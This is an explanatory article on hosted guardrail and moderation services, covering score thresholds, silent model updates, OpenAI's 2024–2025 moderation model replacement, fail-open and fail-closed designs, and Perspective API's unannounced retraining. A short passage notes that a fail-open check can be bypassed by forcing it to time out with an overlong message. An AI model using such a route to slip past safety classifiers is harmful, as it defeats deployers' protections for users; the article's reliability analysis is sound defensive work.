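# Silent updates, deprecations and outages of hosted guardrail services

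## How a hosted guardrail service works and how it can change

A hosted guardrail service is a safety classifier that a vendor runs on its own servers and that other organisations call over the network to check text. The text may be a user's prompt or a language model's reply. The service returns numbers, flags or both, and the application blocks or allows the text based on the result. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral offer such services. The deployer is the organisation that runs the application and relies on the results.

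A deployer who rents a classifier doesn't have to train one, but part of the application's behaviour then depends on the vendor. The vendor can retrain, replace or withdraw the classifier, and the vendor's servers can fail. Any of these events can change what the application blocks, even if the application's own code stays the same. A silent update is a change to the classifier's behaviour that the vendor doesn't announce to users.

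A hosted guardrail service runs a model that its owner can retrain without changing the service's address. Image-labelling services are built the same way, and their answers can change without clear notice. In *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020), Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues sent the same 6,680 images to a widely used image-labelling service every eight days from November 2018 to March 2019. Between the first round and the last, the answers changed for 331 images, about 5%, although the interface stayed the same and the release notes gave little detail.

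### From the message to the reply

A hypothetical garden-supply shop has a chat assistant on its website. A customer types, "What's the quickest way to kill a wasp nest?" The application first sends this text to the guardrail service and waits for a result. If the result is acceptable, the application passes the question to a language model, which writes a reply. The application then sends the reply to the guardrail service and waits for a second result before showing the customer either the reply or a stock refusal. The shop may have further checks of its own, such as a list of banned words. All the checks a request passes through, whoever runs them, form the application's safeguard stack.

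Vendors package these steps differently. AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, can run the whole sequence. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the platform checks the input against every policy the deployer has configured, in parallel to save time. If the input violates a policy, the platform sends the user a preset message and discards anything the language model has generated. Otherwise, the platform checks the reply too, then replaces it, masks sensitive details in it or returns it unchanged.

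OpenAI leaves more to the deployer. It runs a moderation endpoint, an address that only classifies content. In June 2026, according to its *Release Notes*, it added a second route that returns the language model's reply together with scores for both the prompt and the reply. The model generates its reply on this route whatever the scores are, and OpenAI tells developers to review the results before showing anything to a user. If the application streams the reply to the screen piece by piece, the scores arrive only after the full reply has been generated, when the user may already have read most of it.

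Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a guardrail that checks only the input and refuses a bad prompt with HTTP status 403. HTTP status codes are three-digit numbers that web servers use to report how a request went; 200 means success. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, has a built-in filter and returns status 400 when the filter blocks a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

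### Scores and thresholds

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists what its classifier returns: one overall flag, a flag for each category of harm, a score for each category, and the type of input that triggered it. The thirteen categories include harassment and graphic violence. Each score is a number from 0 to 1, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category.

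A threshold is the score at or above which a text counts as a violation. The vendor's threshold determines whether the flag is true or false, but a deployer can ignore the flag and compare the score with their own threshold. Mistral chooses its threshold based on performance on an internal test set and lets deployers substitute their own value for each category. OpenAI's response does not include a threshold, so one participant in a thread on its developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, asked the company to add a "flag_threshold" field.

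In symbols, let *v* be the version of the classifier, *x* a text, and *s_v(x)* the score that version *v* gives the text in one category. With a threshold τ, the application blocks *x* when

*s_v(x)* ≥ τ.

The blocked texts then form the set

*B(v, τ)* = { *x* : *s_v(x)* ≥ τ }.

When a service checks for several categories, each has its own score and threshold, and the application typically blocks a text that reaches any of the thresholds. The same rule works for Azure's filter, which uses four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) instead of numbers.

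The set *B* depends on both *v* and τ. Raising τ from 0.40 to 0.50 releases the texts that score from 0.40 up to just under 0.50 and blocks no new ones. Replacing *v* with a retrained version *v′* can release some texts and block others at the same time. The decision on a text flips exactly when one of the two scores, *s_v(x)* and *s_v′(x)*, is at or above τ and the other is below it. With τ at 0.40, a text whose score rises from 0.39 to 0.41 is newly blocked, while a text whose score rises from 0.02 to 0.12 is still allowed.

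The average shift in scores is a poor guide to how many decisions change. A deployer also needs to know how many texts score near the threshold. Cummaudo and colleagues counted 1,054 changed confidence values in the image service they studied, with an average rise of 0.0977. If every score in a guardrail service rose by that much, an application with its threshold τ at 0.40 would start blocking everything that had scored between about 0.30 and 0.40.

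In a third case, no score arrives, so the service has nothing to compare with τ, and neither *v* nor τ determines what happens to the text.

### What the names fix

An application requests a classifier by a name that can refer to a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is a fixed, named version of a model. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists one, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and says that snapshots let a developer lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent. An alias, such as omni-moderation-latest in the same listing, is a name that the vendor can point at a different snapshot. In the notation above, a deployer who uses the alias lets the vendor choose *v*.

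Vendors are fairly open, in general terms, about the fact that their hosted models change. OpenAI plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibrating. Mistral gives nearly the same warning. Google replaces the model behind a "latest" alias for its Gemini language models with every new release and promises two weeks' notice by email.

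AWS uses the word "version" in a different sense. In AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, a version is a snapshot of the deployer's own guardrail, taken once the deployer is satisfied with its configuration. AWS updates the underlying classifiers periodically and automatically, and recommends that customers keep testing. Pinning version 3 of a guardrail therefore fixes its settings, including τ, but apparently not *v*.

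A name can also stop working because the vendor withdraws the model or endpoint it refers to. Deprecation is the announcement of that withdrawal, and shutdown is the date it takes effect. OpenAI's *Deprecations* defines a model as deprecated once the announcement is made, though the model remains usable until shutdown. OpenAI's older text-moderation models were deprecated and shut down in 2025.

Broadly, the vendor controls the model, the list of categories, the vendor threshold, the target of each alias and the default settings, which apply wherever the deployer has left a field blank. For instance, Mistral's guardrail uses a default classifier unless the request specifies another. The deployer controls its own thresholds, the timeout (how long the application waits for an answer) and the error handling (what the code does when the answer is missing). If the filter is built into the vendor's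 platform, the vendor also controls some of what the deployer otherwise would.

### Kinds of event

The table uses the garden shop as an example for each kind of event. In the first row, the wasp question scores 0.31 for violence before the event, below the shop's own threshold of 0.40.

| Event | Invented example | What the deployer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The wasp question now scores 0.46, and the shop's application blocks it. | A different number, with status 200 |
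| Moved vendor threshold | The vendor lowers its violence threshold from 0.50 to 0.30. The score is still 0.31, but the flag turns from false to true. | A different flag beside the same score; nothing, if the shop keeps no record of flags |
| Changed categories | The vendor splits "dangerous and criminal" in two. The shop's code still looks for the old label. | An error if the code insists on the label, otherwise nothing |
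| Alias pointed elsewhere | The shop calls "guard-latest", which leads to a new snapshot from Tuesday on. | Different numbers, perhaps after an email |
| Shutdown | The vendor gave notice in spring, in an email to an employee who had left the shop. The classifier stops in autumn. | An error on every request from that day |
| Outage | The vendor's servers are overloaded for forty minutes on a Saturday. | Errors or timeouts, then normal service |
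| Wrong answers returned as if valid | A fault strips the text before it reaches the classifier, and every message scores 0.01. | Nothing: status 200 and a well-formed answer |

Errors are easy to detect because ordinary monitoring software counts them. For example, Google typically returns a 404 when a deployer requests a retired Gemini model. Since September 2026, OpenAI's programming interface has also separated two conditions that deployers could confuse. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, status 503 means that a model is temporarily overloaded, and 429 means that traffic has increased too quickly. A deployer can cause the second error itself, as when a shop's successful promotion brings in customers so quickly that its requests to the safety check are rejected.

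A deployer can notice that a score has changed only if they stored the old one. Cummaudo and colleagues found that their image service kept returning status 200 while its labels and confidence values changed, so a program that watched for errors would have missed the changes. The labels changed more than the confidence values did. Across the 331 images, the service added 1,334 labels and dropped 1,127. Guardrail categories also change, though less often. An earlier edition of Mistral's documentation has a single category for dangerous and criminal content. The current edition has two, and adds a category for jailbreaking, the attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. A deployer who had tuned one threshold for the combined category now needs two, and can't use the old scores to set them.

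The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to notice, partly because a low score can be legitimate for more than one reason. When an application sends omni-moderation-latest an image without text, the categories that cover only text get a score of 0. OpenAI documents this, and a separate field in the response shows which input types each score applies to. But code that reads only the score cannot tell whether the image was found harmless or was not checked for that category. Vendors can also introduce faults like this by accident. In September 2026, OpenAI released two chat models with an image-encoding bug that degraded their understanding of images until it was fixed three days later.

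### Fail open and fail closed

When no score arrives, the application can fail open, letting the request continue unchecked, or fail closed, blocking it. While the problem lasts, failing open makes the set *B* empty, and failing closed makes it contain every text. This check therefore stops no harmful messages if the application fails open, and a customer asking about tulip bulbs gets no answer if it fails closed.

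Some services let developers choose whether to fail open or closed. If the block_on_error setting in Mistral's guardrail is on, a failure of the moderation service blocks the request and returns an error that gives the reason. When OpenAI returns scores along with a reply, a failed check leaves an error object where the scores should be. OpenAI's sample code then stops with an exception, so an application that copies it fails closed. A shorter version that treats anything unflagged as safe may fail open without the developer intending it. Microsoft's built-in filter fails open by design.

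Failing open and failing closed each have respected defenders, in different fields. *CWE-636*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, classes failing open as a design flaw. It traces the flaw to a wish to "fail functional" and keep support costs down, and warns that administrators end up with a false sense of security. An attacker can also get past a check that fails open by making it fail, for example with a message too long to score before the timeout.

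*The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, lists failing open among the legitimate ways to keep a service running when something it depends on is unreliable. Its argument is that a service cannot be more available than its critical dependencies, meaning those whose failure makes the service fail too. An application that fails closed makes its guardrail service a critical dependency. If the guardrail service answers 99.9% of the time, its outages alone take the application down for up to 8.8 hours a year. If the application fails open, it runs unchecked during those hours instead, which is probably acceptable for the garden shop but probably not for a chat service for teenagers.

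The timeout is part of the same decision. If an application waits two seconds and the service takes three to answer, the application treats the check as failed, so a short timeout turns a slowdown at the vendor into an outage for the deployer.

### A second check from the same vendor

The request path above contains two checks, one on the prompt and one on the reply. How well the second backs up the first depends on how their failures are related. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*. Suppose each check is out of action 0.1% of the time and the application fails open. If the failures are independent, both checks are missing for one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. If both checks call the same endpoint, the second probability is close to 1 during an outage, and both are missing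 for close to 8.8 hours a year.

The corresponding rule in *The Calculus of Service Availability* is to count a shared component once, however many times it appears in the system diagram, because one failure takes down every part that relies on it.

The prompt check and the reply check also share scoring errors. When OpenAI returns scores with a reply, the one moderation model named in the request judges both the prompt and the reply. If a new version scores recipes for poison too low, it may well miss both the customer's question and the assistant's answer. A classifier from a second vendor is trained differently and runs on a different service, so it is less likely to make the same errors or go down at the same time. The two services can still fail together if both vendors rent space from the same cloud company or use the same network provider.

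## OpenAI's replacement of text-moderation by omni-moderation, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described it as a free set of classifiers, derived from OpenAI's GPT language models, for text that is sexual, hateful or violent or that promotes self-harm. Developers could use it on anything they generated through OpenAI's API, but not yet on traffic from other companies' models.

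Since then OpenAI has replaced the model behind the endpoint at least twice and has withdrawn the names developers had used to request it. It announced these changes publicly and gave six months' notice of the withdrawal. Even so, some deployers found that their old thresholds no longer worked, and some software kept requesting a model that no longer existed.

### Why "stable" did not mean permanent

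Before the replacement, developers could request the classifier by two aliases, text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable. *Moderations*, a reference page from the language-model gateway vendor Portkey, preserves the terms. OpenAI automatically upgraded text-moderation-latest, the default. It promised advance notice before updating text-moderation-stable and warned that this alias's accuracy might be slightly lower.

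The name text-moderation-stable could mislead deployers, because OpenAI had promised only to warn people before it changed the model, not to keep it fixed. On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released text-moderation-007 and reported in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that it had already pointed both aliases at the new snapshot. The announcement does not mention any earlier warning to users of text-moderation-stable. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave customers using the alias for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, two weeks between the new version's launch and the switch.

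From that day, both aliases pointed to the same classifier, so making the cautious choice between them did not change any score. A participant in the forum thread *No access to text-moderation-007* later requested each alias and got text-moderation-007 both times.

A deployer who wanted a classifier that never changed would have had to request text-moderation-007 by name. OpenAI's *text-moderation-stable* lists that name as a snapshot. But in 2024 a participant in another thread, *No access to text moderation models*, reported that the endpoint rejected the name as an invalid value with status 400, so developers apparently could not pin the old model at all.

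### What changed on 26 September 2024

OpenAI launched the replacement, omni-moderation-latest, on 26 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it is based on GPT-4o, a language model that takes images as well as text. The new classifier can classify images in six categories: two for violence, three for self-harm and one for sexual content. Sexual content involving minors remained a text-only category.

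Omni-moderation added two text-only categories, raising the total from eleven to thirteen. "Illicit" covers advice or instructions on wrongdoing, with "how to shoplift" as OpenAI's example, and "illicit/violent" covers the same where violence is involved. None of the old categories covered a question about shoplifting, so deployers had no threshold to adjust for it.

OpenAI also reported that, on its internal multilingual test, the new model did 42% better than the old one overall and improved in 98% of the 40 languages tested (presumably 39). The gain was 70% for languages with little training data, such as Khmer and Swati. The new model did 6.4 times as well in Telugu, 5.6 times in Bengali and 4.6 times in Marathi.

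These comparisons use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier. If the Telugu multiple refers to this area, the old model scored at most about 0.16 in that language. A deployer with many Telugu-speaking users had been running almost no filter, and should have expected the switch to change a great deal.

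AUPRC depends only on how a classifier ranks texts. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, but an application with a threshold of 0.40 would then block far less. A deployer can therefore infer from a 42% improvement that the new model separates harmful from harmless texts better, but not how many texts will cross an existing τ.

OpenAI addressed the thresholds separately, by calibrating the scores. A calibrated score can be read as a probability: of all the texts that score 0.4 in a category, about 40% really violate the policy. In symbols,

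P(*x* violates the policy | *s_v(x)* = *p*) = *p*.

OpenAI added that scores would be "significantly more consistent" across future moderation models. It told developers in a forum post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that thresholds set with one model "should work very similarly" with the next. However, OpenAI still warns developers in its current guide that they may need to recalibrate.

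The promise and the warning are compatible because calibration determines what a threshold means, but not how many texts it blocks. If 50 of 100 texts are violations, a useless classifier that gives every text 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on them, and so is a perfect classifier that gives the violations 1 and the rest 0. At τ = 0.4, the useless classifier blocks all 100 texts and the perfect one blocks 50. Real successive models differ much less, but a more accurate model will still move individual texts across the threshold. OpenAI also defines the probability relative to its own policies, so a correctly calibrated score for the same text can change if OpenAI redefines a category.

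### One prompt under both models

A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, includes both models' full responses to the prompt "Which artist could help with a murder?" The old model scored it 0.066 for violence and did not flag it, while the new one scored it 0.400 and did. The developer thought the endpoint should flag this prompt, but that is arguable, since a crime novelist looking for a cover illustrator might type something similar.

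What the change does to an application depends on the rule the application follows. Judged on the violence score alone, the decisions are:

| Rule | text-moderation-007, score 0.066 | omni-moderation-latest, score 0.400 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow OpenAI's flag | Allow | Block |
| Deployer's threshold, τ = 0.3 | Allow | Block |
| Deployer's threshold, τ = 0.5 | Allow | Allow |

The score rose about sixfold but stayed below 0.5, so a deployer with the threshold τ at 0.5 would have noticed nothing. The two new categories had the highest scores in the response, 0.452 for illicit and 0.418 for illicit/violent, and OpenAI flagged both. Code that loops over only the eleven old labels would have skipped them.

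The unflagged response came from a request that named no model, and text-moderation-007 processed it even though omni-moderation was already available. The developer had written the post to warn others, because OpenAI's documentation showed an example without a model name. Another user had reported the same behavior in the thread under OpenAI's launch post. The reference documentation already listed omni-moderation as the default, but requests that named no model returned the same scores as text-moderation-stable, so deployers who relied on the documented default were still using the old classifier.

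That user also posted both models' scores for the same input. Harassment rose from 0.46 to 0.89 and violence from 0.89 to 0.94, while graphic violence fell from 0.46 to 0.18. Self-harm rose almost eightyfold, from 0.00006 to 0.0047, but remained negligible. With τ at 0.4 in every category, a deployer who switched to the new model would still block this input for harassment but no longer for graphic violence. The scores did not change by a common factor, so a deployer cannot simply rescale the old thresholds.

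The responses also differ in how they identify the classifier. The old endpoint returned the name of the snapshot behind an alias, so a request for text-moderation-latest came back labelled text-moderation-007. OpenAI's launch example for the new model had a similar label, omni-moderation-001, but the murder-prompt response is labelled only omni-moderation-latest, the alias the developer had requested. If responses still take that form, a deployer who logs the label would have no record of when OpenAI pointed the alias to a different snapshot.

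### The notice, the shutdown and two complaints

On 28 April 2025, seven months after launching omni-moderation, OpenAI deprecated text-moderation-007, text-moderation-stable and text-moderation-latest. It recommended omni-moderation as the replacement and shut down all three on 27 October 2025. The entry in its deprecation list does not mention requests that name no model, so it gives no date for their move to omni-moderation, which must have happened by the shutdown.

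In October 2025, with the shutdown approaching, a developer named adharbertwork described testing the new model in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*. The developer's application checked a few thousand texts a day and, with custom thresholds, had been flagging about 10 of them. With omni-moderation-latest, it flagged about 1,000, or almost half, and raising the thresholds did not help enough. If 1,000 was almost half, the total was somewhat more than 2,000, and the share flagged rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%.

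This is one user's account, and it leaves out the thresholds and the texts, so it is unclear how many of the 1,000 were real violations that the old model had missed. The application's code may also have contributed, for instance by reading OpenAI's flag where it should have compared the score with τ. That would explain why higher thresholds did so little.

One respondent told adharbertwork that the new model used a new scale and that every custom threshold needed resetting. As a stopgap, the respondent suggested blocking a text only if OpenAI flagged it and its score reached the deployer's threshold. This rule can never block more than OpenAI's flag alone, but the respondent acknowledged that it may let some flagged texts through.

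The same participant expected the new model's flags to begin near 0.5, but reports in a second thread, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, suggest a lower threshold for violence. A developer building a support bot for a company in Brazil started the thread after the endpoint flagged a customer's message with a violence score of 0.356. The message said that the time clock had failed to register some employees who clocked in that day, and Portuguese uses the verb *bater*, "to beat", for clocking in. Another participant ran the sentence through both models, and only omni-moderation flagged it. A third reported a flag at about 0.35 for "respond in the style of the simpsons".

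Portuguese is one of the languages in which OpenAI says the new model performs better than the old model did in English. A model can improve on average over a large test set and still make new mistakes on particular phrases, and a company that handles time-clock complaints will see this phrase every day.

Calibration offers little protection here, because a score is calibrated for a particular mix of texts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the texts OpenAI used for calibration were violent and that 0.1% of the support bot's messages are. If violent and harmless texts otherwise look alike in the two places, the odds that a message is violent follow from

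odds for the deployer = odds implied by the score × (deployer's base odds ÷ calibration base odds).

A score of 0.36 implies odds of 0.36 to 0.64, or 0.56. The base odds are 0.001 on this company's traffic and 0.111 in the calibration data, a ratio of 0.009. Multiplying 0.56 by that ratio gives odds of about 0.005, so roughly one in 200 messages with this score is actually violent. The company therefore needs a much higher threshold than a forum full of threats would.

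The Brazilian bot's developer stopped using the flag to block texts and began blocking only those with a score above 0.50. This lets through the time-clock complaint and the Simpsons request, but it would also let through the murder prompt, whose highest score was 0.452. Three texts are far too few to show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

Another suggestion in the thread was to call both models and block a text only if both flagged it. This worked until 27 October 2025, when the older model stopped responding.

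### Choosing a new threshold

To recalibrate, a deployer takes a sample of texts from its own traffic and has people label each one harmful or harmless under its own policy, preferably without showing them any scores. It then scores the sample with the new model and counts the errors at each candidate threshold. There are two kinds:

false-positive rate(τ) = harmless texts scoring τ or more ÷ all harmless texts

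miss rate(τ) = harmful texts scoring below τ ÷ all harmful texts

Increasing τ never increases the false-positive rate and never reduces the miss rate. A deployer that wants to keep false positives at or below a chosen rate uses the lowest τ that does so, because a higher value could miss more. If it wants to cap misses instead, it uses the highest τ that stays within the cap.

Suppose a deployer has labelled 1,000 texts, 900 of them harmless and 100 harmful. With the old model and τ = 0.30, its application blocked 9 harmless texts (1%) and missed 30 harmful ones (30%). The new model gives these invented results:

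| τ with the new model | Harmless texts blocked | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 90 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| 0.40 | 36 (4%) | 9 (9%) |
| 0.50 | 18 (2%) | 14 (14%) |
| 0.60 | 9 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 3 (0.3%) | 30 (30%) |

The new model does better than the old one if the deployer raises τ to 0.60 or 0.70. At 0.60, the false-positive rate stays at 1% and the model misses 20 harmful texts instead of 30. At 0.70, the miss rate stays the same and the model blocks 3 harmless texts instead of 9. If the deployer leaves τ at 0.30, the model catches more harmful texts than before but blocks ten times as many harmless ones, and customers are likely to complain first about the blocked harmless texts.

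These figures are imprecise. With 9 errors in 900 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.5% to 1.9%, and with 20 misses in 100, the interval for the miss rate is about 13% to 29%. Choosing τ and measuring its errors on the same sample also tends to understate those errors, so a deployer should test the chosen value on texts not used to choose it.

Harmful texts are often hard to find. If an application like adharbertwork's really receives about 10 a day among 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five, which is too few to estimate a miss rate. The deployer can add harmful texts from elsewhere, because each rate is calculated on only harmful or only harmless texts, so the proportion of the two does not matter. But if all the harmful texts come from those the old model blocked, the sample will contain none that the old model missed, and the measured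 miss rate will probably be too low.

False positives accumulate across categories, so if each of thirteen thresholds wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, together they can flag nearly 13%. The classifier's reliability also varies by category. In June 2026 OpenAI reported AUPRC figures for text ranging from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. The two illicit categories scored 0.747 and 0.725. A deployer moving from the old model has no earlier thresholds for these two and has to start from the labels.

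A deployer with no time to label texts can instead match the number the old filter blocked. If the old filter blocked 10 texts a day, the deployer raises the threshold τ until the new one also blocks about 10. This needs only the old daily count, so it still works after the old model is gone. It keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but it doesn't show whether the right texts are blocked, and it loses any benefit from a model that catches more. After 27 October 2025, only deployers who had stored their old scores could find out which decisions had changed.

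OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. A deployer can follow this advice by setting two thresholds and sending the texts that score between them to a person. In the invented example, a deployer could block texts that score 0.60 or above and review those from 0.40 up to 0.60. The reviewers would see 27 harmless texts and 11 harmful ones.

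### Software that kept the old names

Many deployers rely on a module or framework to send requests to OpenAI, so the model's name is in code that someone else wrote.

Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, has an older OpenAI module that lets editors check their content for moderation violations. Its project page lists 672 sites that report using it. The module's development version dates from 3 July 2024, before omni-moderation existed, and its maintainers now direct people to a newer AI module. On 4 December 2025, 38 days after the shutdown, a user posted a small patch that switched the check to omni-moderation and reported that it worked on one site. Five months later the task was still open in the issue queue, so sites would have had to apply the patch by hand.

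The older module uses the check as an editing aid, so losing it deprives an editor of a second opinion. A failure matters more where software runs the check automatically. Drupal user dudeweb reported such a case with the module that connects Drupal's newer AI system to OpenAI. After dudeweb moved a website to another server, the OpenAI client library found no list of results in the moderation response and raised an error. The site could then no longer create content that involved an automated AI step, so in effect it failed closed.

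The user posted replacement code that, by the user's account, OpenAI had proposed. That code treats two kinds of failure differently:

- If the call to OpenAI raises an ordinary exception, the code passes an exception on, and the check fails. A withdrawn model would presumably end up here.
- If a response arrives without usable results, the code logs a warning and lets the text continue unchecked. A comment in the code describes this as failing open.

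The user reported that the new code seemed to work, although the test it added comes after the line that would have raised the original error. Another user fixed the same error by updating the client library, without changing the check. Neither report establishes the cause or links the error to the withdrawal of text-moderation. The first user's change shows how fixing a broken page can turn a check that fails closed into one that sometimes fails open.

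Spring AI is a framework for building AI applications in Java. In June 2026, more than seven months after the shutdown, Spring's *Moderation* page still gave text-moderation-latest as the default model, so developers who accepted the default were requesting a model that OpenAI had withdrawn. The page's sample code calls the endpoint and reads the flag without handling errors, so if the call throws an exception, the sample stops before it reads the flag. The message then goes through only if the developer's surrounding code catches the exception and continues, so whether an application fails open or closed depends on that code.

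Spring AI 2.0 changed the default moderation model to omni-moderation-latest, according to that version's edition of Spring's *Moderation*. Tzolov (2026) announced the version's general release on 12 June 2026 in *Spring AI 2.0.0 GA Available Now*. The documentation also lists a default of three retries for failed requests, which can help when OpenAI's servers are briefly overloaded but not when a model name has been withdrawn.

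For a developer who relied on the default, upgrading the framework also replaces the classifier but leaves any thresholds tuned on the old model unchanged. The new edition's sample code still prints the old eleven categories but not the two illicit ones. The setting for the model's name has also moved from "moderation.options.model" to "moderation.model", so a developer who pinned a snapshot under the old setting should check that the new version still reads it.

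Documentation also lagged. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page still listed text-moderation names among the accepted values in May 2026. In July 2026, the example in the developer documentation for Drupal's newer AI module still requested text-moderation-latest.

Developers who did receive errors could easily misread them. Before the shutdown, some users whose projects lacked permission for the old model got status 403 with the code "model_not_found". The message named text-moderation-007 even when they had requested an alias, so they could not find that name in their own code. Several of them checked their API keys for a fault. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) reports a partial outage of the endpoint on 1 and 2 November, which could also have caused errors in the first week after the shutdown.

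A request that doesn't name a model won't fail when OpenAI retires one, but its results may change whenever OpenAI changes the default. Coop, a content-review tool from ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source safety software, works this way. ROOST's *OpenAI Moderation API* explains that Coop requests no particular model and will automatically use any new default that OpenAI sets. The thresholds in a Coop user's rules do not change when the default does. Coop offers only seven of the thirteen categories as signals, leaving out harassment and both illicit categories. For the murder prompt, a Coop rule could have used the violence score of 0.400 but not the two higher scores.

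### The position in late 2026

OpenAI's guide still uses omni-moderation-latest in its examples. In May 2026 that alias still pointed to the 2024 snapshot, the only one OpenAI listed. The evaluations in the company's 2 June document dated from that snapshot's release. OpenAI has not yet released a successor that would test its 2024 promise of consistent scores. One forum participant suspected that OpenAI silently adjusts the model and its thresholds in the meantime, but offered no evidence.

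Developers can partly automate their monitoring for the next withdrawal by querying OpenAI's list of models and reading each model's shutdown date, as OpenAI recommends. In 2024, however, a forum participant pointed out that the list did not include moderation models. Developers would need to confirm that it now includes omni-moderation before relying on it for a warning.

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI's deprecation page did not include omni-moderation, the moderation model that OpenAI built on GPT-4o. It listed three snapshots of language models that customers request by name to generate text. Two were of GPT-4o, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and one was of the smaller GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had given notice on 14 October that all three would shut down on 14 January 2027.

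## Perspective API: unannounced retraining, then closure at the end of 2026

Perspective API is a free service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and plans to shut it down at the end of 2026. After the launch, Jigsaw retrained the models, sometimes without telling users, and gave them no way to stay on an older version. Users could compare an old model with a new one only if they had kept the old scores, whereas OpenAI's customers could run text-moderation and omni-moderation side by side for thirteen months because the two had different names.

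Jigsaw (2021) reported in a press release that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports an apparently later figure of almost two billion a day, along with more than 1,000 partners and 18 languages.

The main score, TOXICITY, runs from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), Rieder and Skop explain that at least ten crowd workers rated each training comment, and that the score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. It doesn't measure how bad the comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. Other scores cover insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and severe toxicity.

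Retraining a model affects customers differently depending on how they use the scores. The New York Times built a tool that sorts comments for its moderators and helps them approve the ones most likely to pass. FACEIT, a European gaming platform, used the toxicity score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a person. If all scores fell by the same amount, the order of the comments would not change, but FACEIT would ban fewer players, and a moderator who approves everything below a fixed score would publish more comments unread. Conversation AI, the research effort that produced Perspective's models, advised against fully automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

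### How Jigsaw updated the models

Jigsaw said in its FAQ that its models did not learn continuously but that it updated them regularly. It numbered at least some of the releases. The newest label Rieder and Skop could find in 2021 was TOXICITY@6, from August 2018, and they noted that Jigsaw no longer made recent updates public. Deployers could not use these numbers to stay on one version, because Perspective did not accept requests for earlier versions. Its responses also did not show which version had produced a score.

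Some of the retraining data came from deployers. Perspective stored the comments they submitted unless they set a "doNotStore" flag, and a separate function let them send corrected scores. A newspaper's corrections could therefore help change the scores a gaming forum received.

Users could join an email group, perspective-announce, which Conversation AI described as the place to hear news about the API, such as the addition of new models or the deprecation of old ones. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that Jigsaw also used the group to warn that it could not notify users of every model update and that scores might change unannounced. That warning gave deployers no date on which to recheck their thresholds.

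At least one planned update was large. In February 2022 Google researchers described the next version of Perspective, a single multilingual model that reads text as bytes, roughly letter by letter. The production model that Rieder and Skop had described used a ready-made table to convert each word into a list of numbers. Such models handle words missing from the table poorly, including deliberate misspellings.

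### The same texts in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon and colleagues at the AI company Cohere and its research lab made the best available measurement of how silent updates changed Perspective's scores. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Its creators had used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored both halves. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and measure how toxic its own continuations are.

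The published scores date from before September 2020. In February 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again. The number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the paper's text gives the drop as 49%. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

Roughly one prompt in ten changed classification. About 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

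The full sentences moved even more, because the original bands had been equal by design:

| Toxicity score | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A forum that received exactly these sentences and blocked every one scoring 0.5 or higher would have blocked half of them in 2020 and a quarter in 2023. With the threshold τ at 0.75, the share blocked would have fallen from 25% to about 5%, and with τ at 0.25, from 75% to 51%. The relative drop would therefore have been largest for deployers who blocked only the highest-scoring comments.

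The other scores changed too. To compare them, Pozzobon and colleagues computed the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of each score, which is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. For scores between 0 and 1 it equals

*W* = ∫₀¹ |*F*_old(*t*) − *F*_new(*t*)| d*t*,

where *F*(*t*) is the share of texts that score *t* or less. An application with its threshold at *t* blocks roughly the remaining share, 1 − *F*(*t*). *W* is therefore the average change in the share of texts blocked, taken over every possible threshold.

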